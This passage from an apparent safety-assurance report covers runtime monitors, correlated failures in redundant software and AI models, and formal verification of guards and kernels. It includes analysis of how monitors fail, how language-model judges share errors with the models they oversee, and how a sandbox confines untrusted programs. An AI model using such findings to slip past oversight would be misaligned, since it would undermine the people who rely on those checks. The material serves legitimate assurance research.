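A guard can be simpler if it only has to work in a narrow range of conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having several such guards, each for one situation, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. Selecting the right guard will probably require machine learning, but telling a highway from a city street is much easier than recognising everything on the road.

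Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply a similar idea to evidence. They divide a system's operational design domain, the stated conditions it is meant to work in, into situations such as a calm, rainy night, and keep a separate failure record for each. This can reveal weaknesses that an average hides. If a detector misses one person in 1,000 in most weather but one in 20 in heavy rain, and it rains heavily 1% of the time, the average miss rate is about one in 670. The method assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation, and finer divisions need more data. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 situations, and showing a failure rate below 10⁻³ in every one would take about three million failure-free trials.

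Engineers can also measure how far a perception system's estimates are from the truth and allow for the difference. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses data to work out which true states could have produced each estimate, and corrects the estimate while the car is driving. With perfect information, the simulated car was safe in all 54 test scenarios. With the learned perception system alone, it was safe in nine, and the correction made it safe in 33 of the other 45. In the remaining 12, the true state was outside the range estimated from the data, so the safety theorem did not apply.

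### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

All these methods depend on the system staying within the conditions that its evidence covers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes techniques for detecting when the system has left those conditions. An out-of-distribution detector scores how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm if the score is too high. A guard based on such a detector assumes that unfamiliar inputs get high scores and that the network fails mainly on unfamiliar inputs.

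*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the first assumption often fails. Many detectors rely on the guarded network's internal features or its uncertainty. But training a network to tell cats from dogs doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so it may confidently label an aeroplane as a cat. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used a common detection method to pick out pictures of dogs. Given one picture of a dog and one from the trained classes, the method rated the dog as less familiar about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

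The second assumption is also unreliable, because networks make mistakes on familiar inputs and handle some unfamiliar ones well. Engineers can instead train a monitor to predict the network's mistakes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) does this for a detector that may miss people, using a large general-purpose model. This approach may catch more mistakes, but it adds another unexplained component.

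### Monitors for a landing aircraft

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, an April study, measured how well such monitors work together. Their network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. It made an error on 20% of the test images, under a strict rule that also counted a badly placed outline as an error. The team compared three monitors:

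- A conditions monitor used the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it was on a normal approach, for example within three nautical miles of the runway and rolling no more than 10 degrees.
- An image monitor compared each picture's brightness, colour saturation and amount of detail with the training images, and rejected extreme values.
- A network monitor compared values from inside the network with those that had accompanied correct detections.

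The team reports its results as shares of all images. Converting them gives the following rates.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 23% | 20% | 78% |
| Image | 20% | 19% | 79% |
| Network | 20% | 8% | 62% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 76% |

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the combination did only slightly better than chance. This comparison slightly understates the conditions monitor's value, because a designer may want to reject an image from outside the normal approach even if the network gets it right. The network monitor was the most useful of the three.

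The image monitor did much better on pictures the team deliberately degraded. With the heaviest noise, the network erred on 82% of images and the image monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. With a moderate frosted blur, it caught just 16% of errors. The network monitor did worst under heavy noise, where it caught 6% of errors, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relied on. Dario and colleagues conclude that false rejections are still too common for safety-critical use.

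### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms if failures were rare. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of a network's errors and wrongly rejects 1% of its correct results. If the network errs once in 10,000 images, a million images contain 100 errors, and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also rejects 1% of the 999,900 correct results, which is 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

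In general, if the network errs with probability p, and the monitor catches a share c of errors and rejects a share f of correct results, then the proportion of alarms that are real is

pc / [pc + (1 − p)f].

The table applies this to the same monitor, with c at 99% and f at 1%.

| How often the network errs | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 image in 5 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
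| 1 in a million | 0.01% |

So a monitor that looks excellent in a test with many failures may be unusable with a network that rarely makes errors. If the network gets one result in 10,000 wrong, the monitor can reject only about one correct result in 10,000 for half its alarms to be real.

Each false alarm triggers the fallback or demands somebody's attention. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists alert overload among the ways monitors fail. At ten images a second, a 1% false-alarm rate means a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Designers can reduce false alarms by making the monitor wait for several suspicious images in a row, but this uses up time that the fallback may need.

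*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) offers a more principled way to monitor guards whose safe envelope is itself learned. The monitor accumulates evidence against the envelope throughout an episode of operation and keeps the chance of any false alarm in that episode below a limit the designer sets. This limit does not guarantee that the monitor will detect a bad envelope in time.

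### When harm has no physical boundary

A guard for a general-purpose language model has no simple measurement to check, such as the distance to a wall. Whether the model's output causes harm depends on what the words mean and how someone uses them. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a request to rewrite a passage, which could come from someone improving their English or someone hiding plagiarism. The text may be the same in both cases, so a guard that has only the text can't distinguish them.

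But some outputs are easy to check even if they were hard to produce. If a model writes a program along with a proof that the program meets a specification, a conventional proof checker can test the proof, however the model found it. When a check fails, the verification tool can often produce a counterexample, which the model can use to try again. The table compares this with tasks that are harder to check.

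| Output | What can check it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A program with a proof | A proof checker | Whether the specification is right |
| An engineering design | A simulator | Whether the simulator is accurate for an unusual design |
| A loan decision with a reason | A program containing the lender's policy | Whether the stated reason is the real one |
| Medical advice | A doctor or another model | Whether the judge is right |

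Gopinath (2026) stresses in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* that even a proof covers only what the specification includes. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in the right order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Gopinath argues that a specification should state what a system must be able to do as well as what it may do, because a system that refuses every useful task can satisfy a list of prohibitions.

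For advice and most other writing, only a person or another model can judge the result. A second model gives weak assurance, partly because it may share the first one's mistakes. Rare kinds of failure are another problem, as Bloomfield and Rushby show with an example from Koopman. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses, and another has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, engineers will have seen essentially all the faults in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. A judge trained on the second system's past failures would have no examples of the other 99%.

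The base-rate problem also applies to a model that judges text, but false alarms may be less disruptive, because a system can often hold back an answer while a person reviews it. At the same rates as before, reviewers would read about 10,100 answers out of every million to find 99 harmful ones. It is harder to establish that the model catches 99% of harmful answers, because that requires a reliable way to tell which answers are harmful.

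Designers can restore some measurable limits by restricting what a model's output can do. Gopinath notes that a response that is harmless as advice may have serious consequences if it directly triggers a payment. A conventional program can't determine whether a payment is wise, but it can block any payment above a fixed amount or to an unapproved account.

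## Do redundant parts fail independently?

Using a second model to check the first is a form of redundancy, which means giving a job to more parts than it needs so that the system survives if one fails. Redundancy is attractive for an unexplained component because it seems to make explanation unnecessary. If each of two parts fails once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail only once in a million demands. Engineers can calculate this without knowing why either part fails, but they have to justify the assumption that the failures are independent.

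Independence is often a reasonable assumption for physical breakdowns. A cracked joint in one computer does not affect the joints in another. Butler and Finelli accept independence for hardware if the copies have separate cabinets and power supplies and are electrically isolated and shielded from their surroundings. Two such computers that each break down once in 10,000 hours would both break down in the same hour about once in 100 million hours.

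Identical copies give no such protection against a design mistake, because every copy contains it and an input that triggers it in one will trigger it in the others. This is a common-cause failure, in which several redundant parts fail for one shared reason. The reason can also be physical, such as a flood that reaches both pumps. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that whenever redundant parts' chance of failing varies with their surroundings, we can expect them to do worse than if they failed independently.

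### Two backups that failed with their originals

The first Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. Both had the same hardware and software. One was active, and the other ran alongside it as a backup. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) reconstructs how both stopped within about a twentieth of a second of each other, 30 seconds after lift-off.

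The software included an alignment routine that was useful only before launch. Engineers had kept a setting from Ariane 4 that left the routine running for about 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, which pushed a related number in the routine past 32,767, the limit for a 16-bit integer. The backup unit reached the limit first and shut down. When the active unit did the same, the main computer had nothing to switch to. It read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened, and the rocket broke up.

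The units shut down because their specification required a unit to stop its processor after any software exception, meaning an operation that the program cannot complete. The designers were thinking of random hardware faults, and the rule makes sense for those because the other unit is probably still healthy. On this flight both units were healthy, and the rule shut them both down. The Board recommended that sensors keep sending their best estimate instead of stopping. It also wanted engineers to assume software is faulty until the best available methods show it is correct.

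A similar failure disrupted British air traffic on 28 August 2023. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) describes a primary and a secondary computer that prepared flight plans for air traffic controllers. The two computers had separate power supplies, data feeds and equipment rooms, but ran the same software on the same kind of hardware.

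The trigger was a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It included the code DVL for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, but Deauville in France, near where the flight would leave UK airspace, has the same code. The software confused the two, calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace before entering it, and disconnected itself to keep corrupt data from reaching the controllers. The secondary computer took over, processed the same plan and disconnected itself too. The sequence took about 20 seconds.

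Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the system handled 800 in a busy hour. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million, but it did not directly cause any safety incidents. The software had processed more than 15 million plans before this combination of circumstances arose.

The software's supplier told the review that, with hindsight, the design should have kept the secondary computer from receiving data that had already stopped the primary. The operator uses different software in the backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar, but said cost was the main obstacle to doing so more widely.

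### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The natural remedy is to have separate teams write programs for the same job, run them all and take a majority vote, in the hope that the teams will make different mistakes. Software engineers call this N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports that interest has revived because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce.

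John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, tested this hope in an experiment they published in 1986 and defended in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification for deciding whether to launch a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use. The programs were good by the standards of such experiments. Six never failed, and the average program failed on seven inputs in 10,000.

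If the failures had been independent, two programs of average reliability would both have failed on about one input in two million. The 27 programs form 351 pairs, so about 170 of the million inputs should have caused two or more programs to fail. In fact, 1,255 did, and a few inputs caused eight programs to fail at once. A statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Redundancy still helped a good deal. When three programs voted, the majority was wrong on about four inputs in 100,000, roughly 17 times better than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have cut the error rate by a factor of nearly 500.

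Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, the method's leading advocate, and several of his former students objected that the programs were casual classroom work on a small problem, with too little testing. They said a more disciplined process at UCLA had produced different results. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The newer UCLA study had counted identical faults, which were rare, but had not reported how often versions failed together. In Knight and Leveson's programs, even faults in unrelated parts of the code often caused failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the versions had little room to differ.

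One of the criticisms has more merit than Knight and Leveson allow. Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if several versions make a similar mistake, since otherwise the vote reveals a disagreement. Knight and Leveson reply that a system that gives no answer has also failed, and that by Joseph's standard a program could become perfectly reliable by always aborting. Which side is right depends on whether the system can safely stop. A taxiing aircraft could brake when its computers disagree, so only matching errors would be dangerous, but a rocket in flight has no safe way to stop, so any loss of the majority is fatal.

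Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, but a larger team led by NASA reached the same conclusion with 20 other programs. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes that experiment, in which the departure from independence seems to have been milder. The average program failed on six inputs in 1,000, and a vote of three programs failed on about two in 10,000, roughly twice the rate that independence would give. All these experiments used student programmers, so the size of the effect in industry is uncertain.

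### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given an explanation that only requires some inputs to be harder than others. It applies even if the teams don't copy each other or share any habits.

The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the probability that a randomly chosen team would write a version that fails on x.

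1. Two teams work separately. On input x, each version fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. The system meets inputs at random, so the probability that one version fails is the average of θ(x) over all inputs. Call this m.
3. The probability that both versions fail is the average of θ(x)².
4. The variance of a quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average. So the average of θ(x)² is m² plus the variance of θ.

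This gives

P(both fail) = m² + Var(θ).

The first term is what independence would predict. A variance is never negative, so the average pair can match independence only if every input is equally difficult.

For example, suppose that 1% of inputs each cause a version to fail with probability 0.1, and the rest never cause a failure. One version fails with probability 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³. Two versions both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.1², or 10⁻⁴, which is a hundred times the 10⁻⁶ expected if their failures were independent. The table shows how the probability that both fail changes with the spread of difficulty when the failure probability of a single version is held at 10⁻³.

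| Inputs that can cause a failure | Chance that each defeats a version | Chance that both versions fail |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1% | 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.1% | 1 | 10⁻³ |

In the bottom row, every version fails on the hard inputs, so a second version is useless. A second identical copy is also useless, however much the inputs vary in difficulty, because both copies fail on the same inputs.

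The 1% example shows why. The second version has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on the next input. But if the first version fails on that input, we know the input is a hard one, and the chance that the second version also fails is one in ten.

The formula describes the average over all the pairs of versions that separate teams might write. A particular pair may fall anywhere between never failing together and always failing together. Testing can show how often an engineer's own pair does so only if joint failures are fairly common. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, joint failures would be a thousand times more frequent than predicted, but testers who ran the system for 100 years would probably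 never see one.

### Making the versions differ on purpose

In Eckhardt and Lee's model, every team draws on the same range of methods, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages, algorithms or ways of testing. An input now has two difficulties, θ_A(x) for teams using method A and θ_B(x) for teams using method B. If the average failure probabilities are m_A and m_B, the same reasoning gives

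P(both fail) = m_A m_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, so a pair of versions can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This can happen if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose now that each method has its own 1% of hard inputs, on which its versions fail one time in ten. If the two sets are the same, both versions fail together with probability 10⁻⁴, as before. If half of each set is shared, the probability is 5 × 10⁻⁵. If the sets overlap only as much as chance would produce, on one input in 10,000, it is 10⁻⁶, the same as if the versions failed independently. If the sets do not overlap, the two versions never fail together.

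This is a good reason to choose methods that differ as much as possible, but it doesn't tell an assessor how much credit to give for the difference. According to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, that depends entirely on the covariance. To know the covariance, an engineer would need to know which inputs are hard for each method, and nobody knows that for an unexplained component. Some difficulties also come from the task rather than the method. Two teams working from a specification that omits a hazard will both leave it out, whatever languages they use.

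### The beta factor

Engineers who assess redundant hardware often use a simpler approximation. They call each redundant route from sensor to action a channel, and assume that a fixed share of one channel's failures, called beta, comes from causes that disable the other channel too. The remaining failures are independent. If each channel fails with probability p, then

P(both fail) = βp + [(1 − β)p]².

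With p at 10⁻³ and beta at 5%, the shared causes contribute 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the independent failures only about 9 × 10⁻⁷. The two channels together fail at about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 20 times better than one channel. Full independence would make them 1,000 times better. A third channel would barely help, because in this model the shared cause disables all three.

The model keeps engineers from multiplying small failure probabilities without thinking and directs their attention to the causes that matter, such as shared power, maintenance or software. For hardware, they can estimate beta from records of past breakdowns or from checklists that score how well the channels are separated, but they have no comparable records for new software.

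Beta can also change when a component improves. In the example where 1% of inputs are hard, a tenth of one version's failures coincide with the other's, so beta is about 10%. Better development could halve each version's failure rate in different ways. If each version becomes half as likely to fail on every hard input, beta drops to 5%. If half the hard inputs become easy and the rest stay as they were, beta remains at 10%. A value measured on last year's versions may therefore be too high or too low for this year's.

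### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby proposed a way to multiply two probabilities without assuming that two channels fail independently, for systems that either channel can keep safe by itself. Channel A is complex and certain to contain faults, while channel B is "possibly perfect", meaning it is simple enough that it may contain none. A guard around an unexplained component is a natural candidate for channel B.

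Let p be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and q the probability that B contains a fault that could make it fail. The argument has three steps.

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it has a fault.
2. To be cautious, assume that if B has a fault, it fails every time A does. The system then fails only when A fails and B has a fault.
3. Whether B has a fault was settled when its developers finished it, and does not change from one demand to the next. If p is known, learning that B has a fault tells us nothing more about whether A will fail on the next demand. The probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

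So the system fails with probability at most p × q. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 99% chance that B has no faults, the bound is 10⁻³ × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵.

This independence assumption is different from the original one. B failing on this demand is evidence that the demand is hard, which makes A more likely to fail too, whereas B having a fault is a fact about B's development and is no evidence about this particular demand.

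This arrangement is promising for a learned component because the argument does not depend on explaining channel A. Engineers can estimate channel A's failure probability by statistical testing, which is practical at 10⁻³. The more difficult claim is about channel B, where they can use conventional methods.

Some dependence returns when p and q are themselves uncertain. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a one-half chance that the requirements for both channels are muddled. If they are clear, neither channel will fail. If they are muddled, p is 2 × 10⁻³ and q is 2%. The correct figure is then half of 2 × 10⁻³ × 0.02, which is 2 × 10⁻⁵. This is twice the 10⁻⁵ we would get by multiplying the averages, 10⁻³ and 1%, because p and q are high together. *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, 2016) develops ways to handle this kind of doubt, but they give more conservative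 results.

Zhao also considers a "quasi-perfect" channel, whose failure probability is extremely small but not zero. Allowing for these rare failures adds little to the bound. If there is a 99% chance that B fails no more than once in ten million demands, the system's failure probability rises from 10⁻⁵ to at most 1.01 × 10⁻⁵.

The bound also covers only what channel B includes, so a false reading from a sensor B shares with A can still defeat both. The assessor has to either extend the claim of perfection to everything B relies on or add the shared parts as a separate risk. Bertolino and Strigini add that nobody was collecting the statistics on similar programs that could support such a claim.

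### When the redundant parts are AI models

Asking one language model the same question several times and taking the majority answer fits Eckhardt and Lee's model closely. Each answer is a new draw, but the chance of error on that question is the same for every draw. If the language model gets most questions right but answers a particular question wrongly nine times in ten, a vote of three will be wrong 97% of the time. Voting corrects occasional errors but makes a wrong answer more likely on questions the language model usually gets wrong. The same concern applies when one model writes several versions of a program.

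Using different models is closer to Littlewood and Miller's case, where the covariance matters. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with similar architectures made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differed.

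*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models that resemble it. The models in both studies are now well behind the best ones. If the trend has continued, the best current models make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

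The 60% figure measures how often the models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong. Both quantities matter to a designer who accepts an answer only if two models agree on it. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of four-option questions. If their errors were independent and their wrong answers random, both would be wrong on 1% of questions, and they would agree on a wrong answer on about 0.3%. Now suppose half of each model's errors are shared with the other, and that when both are wrong they choose the same answer 60% of the time. They would then agree on a wrong answer on 3% of questions. Comparing answers would still remove 70% of the errors one model would make alone, but it would let through nine times as many as it would if errors were independent and wrong answers random.

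Bloomfield and Rushby reach a similar judgement about perception systems. They have little doubt that combining diverse systems generally improves reliability, but they find no feasible way to show that the systems fail independently, and no strong reason to believe that they do. Their proposal for a car with a second learned system follows the practice of nuclear plants, where a limitation system steps in when the normal controls let the plant drift. The limitation system makes emergency shutdowns rarer, but the safety claim rests on the shutdown system.

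A designer who has only two models can still test them as a pair. The 3/n rule applies to their joint failures however closely their errors are correlated, so claiming a joint failure rate of one in a million would take about three million cases without a joint failure, as many as a single model would need for the same claim.

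## What does a proof establish about software?

Several of the methods described so far rely on a part simple enough to contain no faults, such as a guard that brakes before a wall or a simple channel beside a complex one. Testing can show that a program has no faults only if the program is small enough to test on every input. Formal verification covers every input at once with a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification. A computer usually checks the proof, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it.

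Suppose a guard has to work out how far an aircraft has strayed from the centreline. It receives the sideways offset in millimetres, negative to the left and positive to the right, and turns it into a distance:

```
distance(offset):
    if offset < 0, return −offset
    otherwise, return offset
```

The specification is a precise statement of what the program must do. Here, the specification could be that the result is never negative. The proof has two cases. If the offset is negative, the program returns −offset, which is positive. Otherwise, the program returns the offset unchanged, and the offset is zero or more.

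This proof is about a model of the program in which numbers can be any size. But a small computer may store the offset in 16 bits, which can hold only −32,768 to 32,767, the same limit that destroyed the first Ariane 5. Because 32,768 doesn't fit, negating −32,768 on most processors gives −32,768. If the aircraft were 32.768 metres to the left, the program would return a negative distance, and a guard that brakes when the distance exceeds 1.5 metres would do nothing. The proof is valid, but its model doesn't match the computer. With a 16-bit model, the proof would have failed at exactly this value and revealed the fault.

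The specification is also too weak, because a program that always returns zero would meet it, yet the guard would then never brake. A better specification would also require the result to equal offset or −offset.

A proof's trusted base is everything it assumes to be correct. In this example, that means the specification, the model of the computer's arithmetic and the program that checks the proof.

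### A proof about an operating system kernel

A kernel is the part of an operating system that shares the processor, memory and devices among all the other programs, so a fault in it can break the barriers between them. MIT uses a small one called xv6 for teaching. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes a proof about xv6 that the two researchers completed with AI agents in 102 days. The kernel has 6,657 lines of code, and the proof has about 1.6 million. Software tools generated a fifth of those lines, and the agents wrote the rest. Kaashoek and Zeldovich planned the proof and designed many of its intermediate specifications, but they did not have to read it, because a program called Rocq checked it.

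The proof is about the exact bytes that the processor runs, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. The main difficulty is that many things happen at once. Eight processors run the kernel together, a disk can write to memory at any moment, and the power may fail between any two steps. Nobody could examine every possible order of events, so the proof uses concurrent separation logic, which tracks the ownership of each piece of memory.

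For example, two processors may both need to add one to a shared counter. If both read 5 before either writes, both write 6 and one addition is lost. A lock prevents this, and the proof handles it as follows:

1. While nobody holds the lock, the lock owns the counter.
2. A processor that takes the lock also takes ownership of the counter, so no other processor can read or change it.
3. The proof can now treat the addition as if nothing else were running.
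4. When the processor releases the lock, it gives the counter back.

Each function gets its own proof under these rules. Because the rules prevent conflicting access, the separate proofs combine into one theorem about every possible order of events.

The theorem concerns what appears on the screen. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. The theorem also covers several other commands, and files that must survive a restart. None of this would hold if the kernel mixed up two programs' memory or loaded the wrong program.

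The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, ten in the kernel and one in a text-search program. One bug let a processor run instructions left over from an earlier program that had used the same memory. Another was a missing setting in the start-up code. Developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware, and more testing there would never have revealed this bug because the emulator's default setting differed from the official one.

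### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem limits what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so a kernel that froze at start-up would satisfy the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 to confirm that it does respond. The theorem also does not rule out one program learning another's secrets.

The proof also depends on a model of the hardware. The researchers took the official formal description of RISC-V, the processor design that xv6 runs on, and added their own models of memory, devices and power failures. They compared the result with an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor in 77 tests, which revealed 35 discrepancies. Some were harmless, but their model disk always carried out requests in order, while the emulator's could reorder them, so they had to correct the model and then part of the proof. They also found a bug in the official RISC-V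 description.

To understand exactly what the theorem means, a reviewer would have to read about 4,600 lines of definitions and another 21,000 lines of the RISC-V model. This is far less than 1.6 million lines, but about four times the length of xv6, so the proof doesn't reduce the reading for a kernel this small. Its advantage is that much of what the reviewer must still trust describes a standard processor, which many other people also use and test.

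### An unproved program in a proved sandbox

The theorem also covers programs that nobody has verified. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added a sandbox, a restricted setting for running such programs, to xv6. The kernel refuses six kinds of request from a sandboxed program, including requests to open or delete files and to kill other programs. The program can still calculate, use memory, start other programs under the same restrictions, and write to the screen or to any file already open for it.

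Proving something about a completely arbitrary program sounds impossible, but the argument is an induction much like the one for the vehicle and the wall:

1. The program starts in the processor's user mode, where the hardware confines it to the memory that the kernel has assigned to it.
2. The processor carries out the program's next instruction, which may be any pattern of bits.
3. Whatever the instruction was, either the processor is still in user mode with the same limits, or control has passed to the kernel at an entry point that the kernel chose.
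4. If the processor is still in user mode, the argument repeats from step 2. If the kernel has control, the proof about the kernel applies.

Step 3 required the proof to cover every possible instruction, which unexpectedly revealed that one RISC-V instruction lets an ordinary program put the processor to sleep. This is safe because the kernel's timer wakes the processor again.

Once a sandboxed program has run, the theorem no longer limits what the screen may show. The program might stay connected to the screen and print a convincing imitation of the normal prompt. But the kernel stays sound, the program can change only the files already open for it, and the full theorem applies again after a restart. These guarantees don't require anyone to explain the program, which could be a learned controller, malware or random bits.

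The theorem's omissions matter more in this setting. The guard on the vehicle had to run its check every T seconds, and the controller had to be unable to alter the guard's data or block the guard. If both ran on xv6, with the controller in the sandbox, the theorem would guarantee that the guard's data was protected. It would not guarantee that the guard got any processor time, because it does not cover progress. A designer would need a separate argument for that, such as one based on fixed time slots for each program.

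A sandbox also can't check whether a permitted action is a good one. If the controller has to send steering commands, the sandbox will let it send bad ones, and the guard must block those.

Engineers have already relied on proofs of isolation outside the laboratory. Kaashoek and Zeldovich cite an autonomous helicopter that ran on seL4, an earlier verified kernel. The kernel's proofs showed that untrusted software on board could not interfere with critical parts.

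### The cost of a proof

When people had to write proofs by hand, the work was too much for most projects. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes seL4 as the first general-purpose kernel with a full proof that its C code meets its specification. Its developers published the proof in 2009. CompCert is a compiler for most of the C language, with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source program specifies. According to Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and about 200,000 lines of proof and supporting material. CompCert had about 6,000 lines of compiler code and 32,000 lines of proof.

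Re-verifying seL4 after changes also took a lot of work, about a person-year for one added feature. Donaldson recalls that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis predicted this in 1979, when they argued that verification would fail in practice because real programs keep changing.

The xv6 proof suggests this objection is now much weaker. Developers changed the kernel's code 26 times during the project. Each change moved instructions to new addresses and broke many proofs, but the agents typically repaired them in 35 minutes. The slowest repair took 12.2 hours and involved a new check in the code. Most of these changes were simpler than a new seL4 feature, so the comparison with a person-year is inexact, but the gap is very large.

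Kaashoek and Zeldovich spent less than $3,000 on AI subscriptions, plus the cost of rented computers. They also put in considerable time of their own and typed about 6,000 instructions to the agents, totaling 160,000 words. The agents were good at finding proofs but poor at choosing useful abstractions, and several times they made no progress for days until the researchers restated the problem.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that AI agents reduced the human time needed to produce security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language designed for verification, by a factor of 20 to 40. This estimate comes from a single comparison with a junior developer, who had needed about six weeks, or 240 working hours, to write and verify an encryption program called FrodoKEM. When AI agents wrote a comparable program, human supervision took about six hours, a 40-fold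 reduction. Including the time spent on review and on preparing the agents' instructions lowers the factor to about 20.

Philipp calls this comparison illustrative only. It counts human hours but not the agents' running time, although the fees came to only about €150 for FrodoKEM and two other programs together. The proof established that FrodoKEM would never hit a run-time error, such as reading outside its memory, but not that it encrypts correctly.

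*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reports a similar result. A general-purpose coding agent was given 4,257 lemmas from Iris, the logic library behind the xv6 proof, and proved them all, with up to thirty attempts at each. Earlier automatic systems had managed between 12% and 48% on collections that were mostly easier. However, people had already found the right statements to prove, and their proofs were public, so the model may have seen some in training.

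*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how one specialist directed AI agents for five weeks to produce a partly verified system, from application software down to a processor design ready for manufacture. In the first version submitted, about 32% of the processor's one-bit memory cells came from machine-checked descriptions, and agents had written the rest in an ordinary hardware language.

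### Bugs in verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research systems that came with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, which is hard to get right.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | Nothing required the system to carry out each request exactly once |
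| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could accept an incorrect program |
| Code connecting the verified part to its surroundings | 11 | A server crashed when a client's request arrived in pieces |

The team spent more than eight months on the study and found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, whereas it found many protocol bugs when it surveyed mature unverified systems. The proofs had therefore worked, but all three systems still had serious faults, mostly in connecting code that relied on a false assumption about the network or the disk. The affected specifications, tools and connecting code typically came to only a few hundred lines, so engineers can test them heavily. The team built a toolkit for this purpose that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

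A proof can remove nearly all doubt about the code it covers. The remaining doubt is about the trusted base and the connecting code, and the 2017 results suggest that it is not small. This affects how far an assessor can treat a verified guard as "possibly perfect".

Newer projects have also had errors that their proofs didn't catch. In one of Philipp's programs, an agent swapped two items in the formula for an encryption key. The program still passed every proof, because nobody had specified the formula as something to prove. It also completed its opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used program for secure connections, and the error appeared only when the first encrypted message came out wrong. An early version of FrodoKEM also passed every proof, although one step was correct only for FrodoKEM's smallest key size.

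### Testing the specification

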